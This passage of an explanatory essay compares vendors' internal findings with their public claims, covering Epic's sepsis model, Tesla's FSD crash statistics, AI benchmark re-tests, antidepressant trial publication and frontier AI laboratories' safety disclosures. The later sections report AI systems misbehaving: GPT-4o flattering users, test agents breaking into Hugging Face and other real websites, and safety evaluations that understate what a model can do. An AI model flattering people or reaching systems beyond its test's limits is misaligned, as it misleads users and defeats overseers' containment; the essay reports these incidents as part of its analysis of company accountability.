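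Timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may rise at 12:15. A test that counts this as a prediction gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment. But they also cite an outside test that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The patients were different, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that Epic's figure was a real result for an easier and less useful task.

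The model's performance also varied by hospital. A follow-up by researchers from Michigan and two other universities covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. A large university hospital like Singh's may therefore have been an unusually hard test.

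#### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients' data. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, an Epic spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. Experts published the definition in 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so the explanation holds only if Epic had chosen its definition well before the release. The spokesperson also said that work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic may have known about weaknesses in the old model by then, or it may simply have been replacing an ageing product.

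The new version has done much better in outside tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Singh was one of the researchers. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83–0.86 that Epic had reported to the team from Epic's own tests. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its best result was slightly above the range in Epic's original documents, and its worst was close to what Singh's team had found in 2021.

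The table gives the new model's results at a threshold where it caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Epic's customers could have expected this many false alarms, since Dutta and colleagues report that only 14–20% of alerts were correct at the same recall in Epic's own validation.

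An independent test can still depend on the vendor's choices. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers the model's recall there from 60% to about 42% (0.6 × 0.7). That may be too harsh, since an early-warning tool can do little for patients who are already septic when they arrive, but a hospital that expects the tool to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer.

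All four systems had also trained the model on their own patients, so their results are weak evidence of how it performs without local training. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without that training and found a similar AUC per hospital stay, 0.86. But the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies to reduce the number of alerts, so hospitals may have to choose between too many alerts and badly timed ones.

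Some of the people who had challenged the vendor's older claim re-tested its newer one, and it held up. The older claim still matters because more than 100 health care organizations were using the original model in August 2025.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving statistics

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, can handle city streets as well as highways, but the driver must still supervise it. In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". In November, Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. Both claims were based on Tesla's published safety statistics, which the plaintiffs in the Florida Autopilot trial had also challenged.

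Reuters (2026) examined Tesla's method, asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it, and commissioned a new calculation. Ten of the 11 called Tesla's statistics misleading marketing.

The largest measured error comes from comparing different types of crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed. For other vehicles, it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Suppose that, over the same distance, Teslas have one airbag crash and average cars have ten tow-away crashes, three of them with airbags. Tesla's method would make its cars look ten times safer, but comparing only airbag crashes would give a ratio of three to one.

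Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan scientist and former statistician at the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, calculated from real data that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times farther between airbag crashes than the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked his calculation. The federal data that Tesla used include airbag crashes, so the company could have made the same comparison.

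Benedetti warned that this does not make FSD three times safer, because other problems remain. One is the type of road, which also made Tesla's Autopilot figures look better than they should have. The ten-times figure included Autopilot miles, which were mostly on highways. Tesla dropped Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 and now claims that FSD is seven times safer, hence the 85% (1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86). But according to Tesla's data, people use FSD mostly on highways too. Drivers can also switch FSD off when a situation looks difficult, so humans drive the hardest stretches of road.

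Another problem is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so a comparison with all vehicles attributes the benefits of a newer car to FSD.

Reuters did not estimate how much road type and vehicle age inflate Tesla's figure. But because the errors multiply, they wouldn't need to be large to cancel the remaining advantage. In the table, the first correction comes from real data, though Benedetti calculated it for the earlier figure, and the other two are invented.

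| Correction | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| Tesla's current claim | 7.0 times |
| Same type of crash (divide by 3) | 2.3 times |
| Same mix of roads (divide by 1.5, invented) | 1.6 times |
| Cars of similar age (divide by 1.5, invented) | 1.0 times |

FSD would keep some advantage if the corrections were smaller, but would do worse than an ordinary driver in a similar car if they were larger. In the earlier invented example for Autopilot, the mix of roads alone accounted for a factor of 2.4.

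Tesla may also undercount its own crashes. It counts a crash only if FSD was on at the time or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. If a driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, the crash appears in NHTSA's reports but not in Tesla's statistics. Two US senators also told NHTSA in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many crashes are missing for either reason.

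The main weakness of this re-test is that Tesla does not publish its underlying crash data, so Benedetti could correct the figure for other cars but had to accept Tesla's count of its own crashes. NHTSA isn't much better placed because, as the senators point out, it does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The senators argue that Tesla's failure to use the airbag data suggests it may have chosen the misleading figure intentionally. That is a fair suspicion, but it is also possible that an analyst was careless and nobody wanted to correct a flattering result.

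Reuters also spoke to nine former employees who labeled video from FSD cars, and to a former self-driving engineer. They described cars failing to stop for school buses and nearly hitting children. These accounts are weak evidence about how often FSD fails, since Tesla assigned the labelers clips to review and Reuters did not see the videos. They are more useful as a clue to what Tesla measures. Two large screens in the Utah office displayed the number of miles between driver interventions, a standard measure of self-driving performance. One former employee said the number went up and down "like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Dated readings from those screens would be an internal finding to compare with the public claim, like the dashboard in the Nate case.

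Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. It says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and it has often cited such warnings in court. The warnings don't address the claim that supervised FSD is seven times safer, though they are a reasonable answer to anyone who thought the car could drive itself.

#### The Dutch approval

Tesla also used the statistics to seek approval in Europe, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Electrek reports that in a November 2024 letter to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, Tesla linked to its safety report and wrote that greater use of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW approved the system in April 2026 after more than a year of testing. Tesla then sent Swedish officials slides with the seven-times figure and a claim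 that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to IT之家's *为拿FSD欧洲许可，特斯拉被指提交了夸大的安全数据* (2026). Researchers told Reuters that the 32,000 figure assumes Teslas on FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles.

Reuters later reported that RDW said it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. If so, the approval is independent evidence that FSD met the regulator's requirements, but not for the seven-times claim. RDW did not say whether it had checked Tesla's US figures, and it has not published its own test data, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of results.

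The requirements were looser than a driver might assume. Until November 2026, the approved software could exceed speed limits by up to 50%, so it could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW then accepted Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says EU governments may vote on December 15 on approving the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

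### Waymo's crash data

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also claims to be safer than human drivers, but it has made its claim much easier to check. Its cars have no driver, so it compares software with people, whereas Tesla compares people who have FSD with people who don't. Because passengers cannot switch the software off on a difficult street, the comparison includes everything the car meets on its route.

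Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in a way that avoids several of the errors in Tesla's comparison. It looks at drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods where its cars operate, and counts the same kinds of crashes on both sides, such as those that deploy an airbag or cause a serious injury. It also describes the weaknesses in its data and works with outside researchers to publish its results in peer-reviewed journals, according to Reuters.

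Peer reviewers can spot a mismatched comparison, but they do not normally audit a company's mileage, and NHTSA requires neither Waymo nor Tesla to report it. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. The senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, and NHTSA's crash data would not include such an incident unless there had been a collision. Waymo's figures deserve more trust than Tesla's, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

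### Benchmark scores at AI laboratories

Language models are relatively easy to re-test because outsiders can often give them the same questions the developer used. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own result with the developer's score.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
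|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It looked for, but did not find, signs that developers had let a model answer each question many times and reported the most common answer, which can raise the score.

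The test could detect only fairly large exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores had a standard error of two to three points, so a developer could have overstated its score by about four points, and in some cases six, without being detected. Mistral had not published its own score, so the table uses another evaluator's result that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured, and the seven reported scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more would favor the developers about 6% of the time. This is at most a hint that developers slightly overstate their scores, and the differences are far smaller than the threefold error in Tesla's comparison.

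A re-run also cannot detect every way of inflating a score. GPQA's questions are public, so a model that had seen the answers in training would do equally well for its developer and for Epoch AI. These results also cover only one benchmark and models released up to 2025, so they may not apply to other benchmarks or later models.

#### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch created with OpenAI's funding and mostly keeps private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored more than 25% on the benchmark, when no other model had passed 2%. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

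The difference is too large to be due to luck, since a score of 10% on Epoch's 290 problems has a standard error of less than two points. But Epoch offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it had used an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing time. An OpenAI employee later said that the company had optimized the public version for speed and everyday use.

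The two scores therefore probably describe different systems, and OpenAI's may well have been accurate for the one it tested. But customers could not expect the same performance, because the model they got in April was not the one that earned the headline score. The episode is now mostly of historical interest. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch has since declared even FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it.

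#### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which came close to its advertised score on GPQA, did much worse in another re-test. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score that ranked second in Chatbot Arena's user votes. Meta had earned that score with an "experimental chat version" that it tuned for conversation and did not release. When the site tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

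The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants and denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Picking the best of 27 would raise a score somewhat by luck alone, as the earlier calculation showed, but the fall of 30 places is more simply explained by the switch to a different version. The operators disputed parts of the study, saying that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that a company that submits fewer models than its rivals is not being treated unfairly. This response addresses the complaint about fairness between companies better than it helps readers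 learn how many variants a company tried before reporting a score.

The second vote count proved that the advertised rank did not carry over to the product. It could not prove that Meta knew this. Likewise, Singh's 0.63 could not prove what Epic knew about its model, and Benedetti's calculation could not prove what Tesla knew about its crash data. Some evidence suggests that Meta did know, but it comes from the company's own announcement, which included a note identifying the version it had tested.

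## How common the gap is: surveys of many products and companies

The cases described so far came to light because a car crashed, an employee leaked files or a researcher doubted a figure. They show that gaps occur but not how often, because nobody counted the vendors whose private and public results agree. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose vendors without regard to whether anyone suspected them, and compare each one's unpublished results with its claims. Researchers have come close to doing this for antidepressants, but for AI they have mostly counted how much evidence vendors publish, which doesn't show whether the vendors' claims match their internal results.

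### Antidepressants

To sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it plans to rely on, and say in advance how it will analyze them. Later it must submit the results, good or bad, with the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked the published record of 12 antidepressants against the FDA's reviews, looking for a journal article on each of the 74 trials reviewed.

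| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive.

Unpublished trials explain only about half of this difference. If the same 23 trials had gone unpublished but the journal articles had matched the FDA's conclusions about the others, 37 of 51 trials (73%) would have looked positive. The remaining increase came from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In each of those trials, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the outcome the company had chosen in advance, so the article highlighted a more favorable result. Nine of the 11 articles left out the original outcome.

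The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but their benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Although their comparison was unusually complete, Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held results back or the journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison of journal articles with FDA reviews for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The articles accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half, and it almost vanished when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Results varied by drug, so an industry average can be a poor guide to any one company. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, while journal articles matched the FDA's judgments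 on every trial of the two newest drugs.

No comparable archive exists for AI. Vendors generally do not have to announce their tests in advance or give anyone the full results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company must submit clinical evidence to get an AI medical device certified in the European Union, but that the public cannot see this evidence. The FDA publishes summaries for AI devices, but it authorized about 97% of these devices through a route that requires the company to show its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a clinical test.

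### AI medical products

Counting published studies cannot show whether a vendor is hiding a bad result, never tested its product, or saw no reason to write up a good result.

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products on sale to European radiologists and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had a study that measured their effect on doctors' judgments, patients' health or costs, not just their accuracy. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the search in March 2023 and found at least one study for 66% of 173 products. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one study rose from 39% to 81%.

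That rise suggests that many vendors in 2020 had not published *yet*. About two-thirds of the products with a known launch date had been on sale for less than two and a half years. But the later studies may overrepresent favorable results, and only 45% of them were independent of the vendor.

Public evidence is also missing for many AI medical devices in the United States. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's public documents on 903 devices. They found a clinical study for 56%, an explicit statement that there was none for 24%, and neither for the other 20%. Only 36% of the devices with a study had a published figure for sensitivity, the medical term for recall. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked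 at 691 devices and found only three with data on patient outcomes.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to a registered trial. That is probably an undercount, because the study found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed trials that companies registered later. Only 12 of the 34 had posted results. Of these counts, this one comes closest to evidence of withholding, because a company that registers a trial and never reports it may have disliked the result, but some of the trials may still be running.

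#### Recalls

If missing evidence often concealed bad products, devices without published studies should be recalled more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined.

| Clinical study, according to FDA documents | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
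|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices with no information about a study were recalled at almost the same rate as devices that had no study. A hospital could therefore reasonably have taken missing information as a bad sign, as buyers do in the unravelling argument.

The evidence for this pattern is limited, though, because it rests on 43 recalls and other features of the devices matter more. Companies recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only products. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with no information had about 1.4 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.5, so the data are compatible with no difference.

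Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They counted 60 of 950 devices with at least one recall, and the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

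Even a firm link would be weak evidence of concealment. Companies recall devices for ordinary reasons such as labeling errors, and a company that never tested its product may learn of a fault only when its customers do.

### What vendors tell government buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organizations, asks vendors to fill out a 23-question fact sheet about their AI systems, including how well the systems perform. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 completed sheets and draws on interviews with 19 people who write or use them.

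Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure but gave no number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not easily check or compare them. Several vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police department would also want to know how many of the faster reports contained mistakes. These answers resemble metric substitution, although the question was open-ended and a vendor could have misread it in good faith.

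The interviews help explain the blanks. Vendors worried that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how it had been trained. Some saw the sheet mainly as advertising. These reasons would also lead vendors with good results to leave answers blank. Vendors are unlikely to admit in an interview that they are hiding a bad result, so the study cannot show how often that happens.

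### Ratings of AI laboratories

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build general-purpose models on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The score fell partly because the researchers set stricter criteria for several items and scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. But some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

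Most of the companies published many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Companies earn points on the index for publishing information, which is not checked against their internal records. IBM's score of 95, the highest ever, is therefore evidence of openness, but not that each of its claims matches what its staff know.

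The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers behavior as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, using public material and, for five of the companies, survey answers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also reports that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring statements diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A company could have this kind of gap and still report every test result accurately.

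#### Whether published results support the conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish to argue that their models are not too dangerous to release. OpenAI's o3 model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its threshold for high risk but did not explain how it reached that conclusion from the results. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human scores or saying what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

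In these cases the laboratories failed to explain their conclusions, though they may have had good unpublished reasons for them. Stein-Perlman's other criticism is more troubling because it concerns the internal findings themselves. Testers can underestimate a model if they give it too few tools or attempts, so a laboratory can honestly publish a result that makes its model look too safe. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow for several attempts.

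Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because outsiders cannot see enough to survey the problem systematically. The examples show how large an underestimate can be but not how large it usually is. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the laboratories have since replaced them.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who studied how corporate frauds come to light, have also estimated how many go undetected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed, so honest and dishonest clients alike came under extra scrutiny.

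Suppose new auditors exposed fraud at six in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at two in every 100 other companies. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of cases, and fewer if the new auditors also missed some. These numbers are invented, but the researchers also estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

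Multiplying the known AI cases by three would be a mistake. The estimate concerns large US companies whose accounts an outside auditor checks every year. Most AI claims get no such check, which suggests that a smaller share of gaps comes to light. But anyone with access to a chatbot can re-test it, as Epoch AI did, whereas outsiders cannot redo a company's accounts. Many gaps also come from honest mistakes or from tests the vendor never ran, rather than from fraud.

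The method could apply to AI vendors better than the number does. It would need an event that exposed many vendors' records at once, whether or not anyone suspected them, such as the failure of a testing firm that many of them used. A regulator could find out more directly how common the gap is by inspecting the test records of randomly chosen vendors.

Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggested that pressure from investors may lead such companies to launch too early. But if those companies also sell to more hospitals, more people are in a position to notice faults in their devices, so the difference in recalls may partly reflect how often faults are noticed rather than how often they occur.

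## Frontier laboratories: their own admissions and the charges against them

Frontier laboratories advertise performance as other vendors do, as Meta did with Llama 4's leaderboard rank. They also make safety claims. Overstating a model's abilities makes its performance look better, but a laboratory looks safer if it understates what the model could do in the wrong hands or overstates the safeguards around it.

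The same test can supply both kinds of claim. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks when testers allow it one attempt at each, and 70 when they allow ten. Its developer would rather quote 70 when selling to security firms and 40 in the safety report. In practice, the choice can change a score by at least this much, as the jump in Google DeepMind's recalculated score on a test of AI research showed.

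Independent re-testing exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model, but it is often impossible for frontier laboratories' models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best product and did not plan to release it. Outsiders can't query a model like that. Safeguards are even harder to check. If a company claims that a filter runs on all its traffic, the claim covers channels that no customer sees, and a single exception makes it false.

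The laboratory itself may not know what happened in its tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The news prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had unintentionally given its models open internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the models had hacked real websites in three incidents. Before July, staff at either company could have sincerely but wrongly assured the public that their tests were contained.

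### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "we fell short." At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained why its review had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked that risk. The company went ahead with the release because of "positive signals" from users, according to a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech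 Brief*.

An A/B test of this kind measures whether people like a model, and many people like flattery. If 60% of users prefer a version that praises their business plans, that version scores higher because of this fault. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its measured results overrule its testers' impressions.

Unlike Watson's results or Facebook's hate-speech figures, OpenAI's measured results were good, and an auditor who compared them with the company's public statements would probably have found no conflict. The only negative sign was a few testers' unease, which is thin evidence for stopping a release. OpenAI's admission that it knew of a specific risk and had not measured it is more damaging. This is closest to an untested claim, if releasing a model to the public implies that its maker has checked for the risks it knows about.

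### Anthropic's missing filters

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that until that April the filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for.

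A software flag intended for internal use caused the fault by switching off the blocking. It also switched off the logging that would have revealed the fault.

While the lapse continued, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the first of its periodic assessments of the danger its models pose, and rated the risk as very low. In its safety policy from the same period, the company envisaged that its safeguards would continue to apply to all its models, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low.

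On this account, Anthropic's staff believed the February rating when they published it. The delay after April is harder to excuse. If the company discovered the lapse when it switched the filters on, it went about four months without disclosing a finding that undermined its published rating, though it may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened.

#### What the review of the chats can show

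To look for misuse, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms during the lapse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

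The result is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors. Suppose the automated review was poor and caught only one case of misuse in ten. If there had been 29 cases, the chance of catching none would have been

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

so a much larger number is unlikely. This assumes that the review had an independent chance of catching each case. A careful attacker who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces might have evaded it every time.

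The evidence about red-teamers is weaker. Their job is to ask dangerous questions, so a real attacker among them would have been hard to spot. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. A company of Anthropic's size could easily have read the other 348.

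Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it adds that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### How much a company's own disclosures prove

Anthropic published all this voluntarily, and The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so an admission like this is strong evidence that the failure happened. It is much weaker evidence of how many other failures there were, since a company can report only the failures it notices and will publish only some of those.

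A laboratory that publishes fewer failures may have more of them. If one laboratory has 20 serious failures, notices ten and publishes eight, while another has 40, notices four and publishes two, a reader who counts only published failures would trust the second, which has twice as many. Readers face the problem that Dye described, because a silent laboratory may have found nothing, hidden something or never looked.

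In its August report, Anthropic described several failures that it had been slow to notice. According to thezvi, the company had misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehavior out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. More than once, it also believed it had stopped its models' private reasoning from influencing their training rewards, then found more cases where it did. A few contractors also gained unauthorized access to its models, which Anthropic learned from an outside tip.

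Omissions are harder to assess, but the August report offers some unusual evidence. Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The model wrote that the section it reviewed was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail.

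This exercise compared a private record with a public claim, and the company acknowledged a small gap, but the review lasted 24 minutes and was done by the company's own product. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had reviewed part of the February report, but that part covered the automation of research, not biological weapons. Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar asked Anthropic for a second time whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in its tests before July 23, and complained that the company's first reply had not addressed the question.

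A laboratory can also disclose a finding in full but change the standard it applies. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may be justified, and thezvi considered it a reasonable description of the main danger while worrying that it ignores others. But someone who read only that the models were below the threshold would not know that it had changed.

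Ratings such as "low" are even harder to hold a company to, because they have no numerical definition and so no test result could show them to be false. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", although it wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

### Disputes over safety frameworks

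A laboratory's safety framework, its published rules on which test results trigger which safeguards, gives outsiders something more concrete to check. If the laboratory promises a safeguard at a certain level of danger and announces that a model has reached that level, anyone can ask whether the safeguard is in place.

#### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

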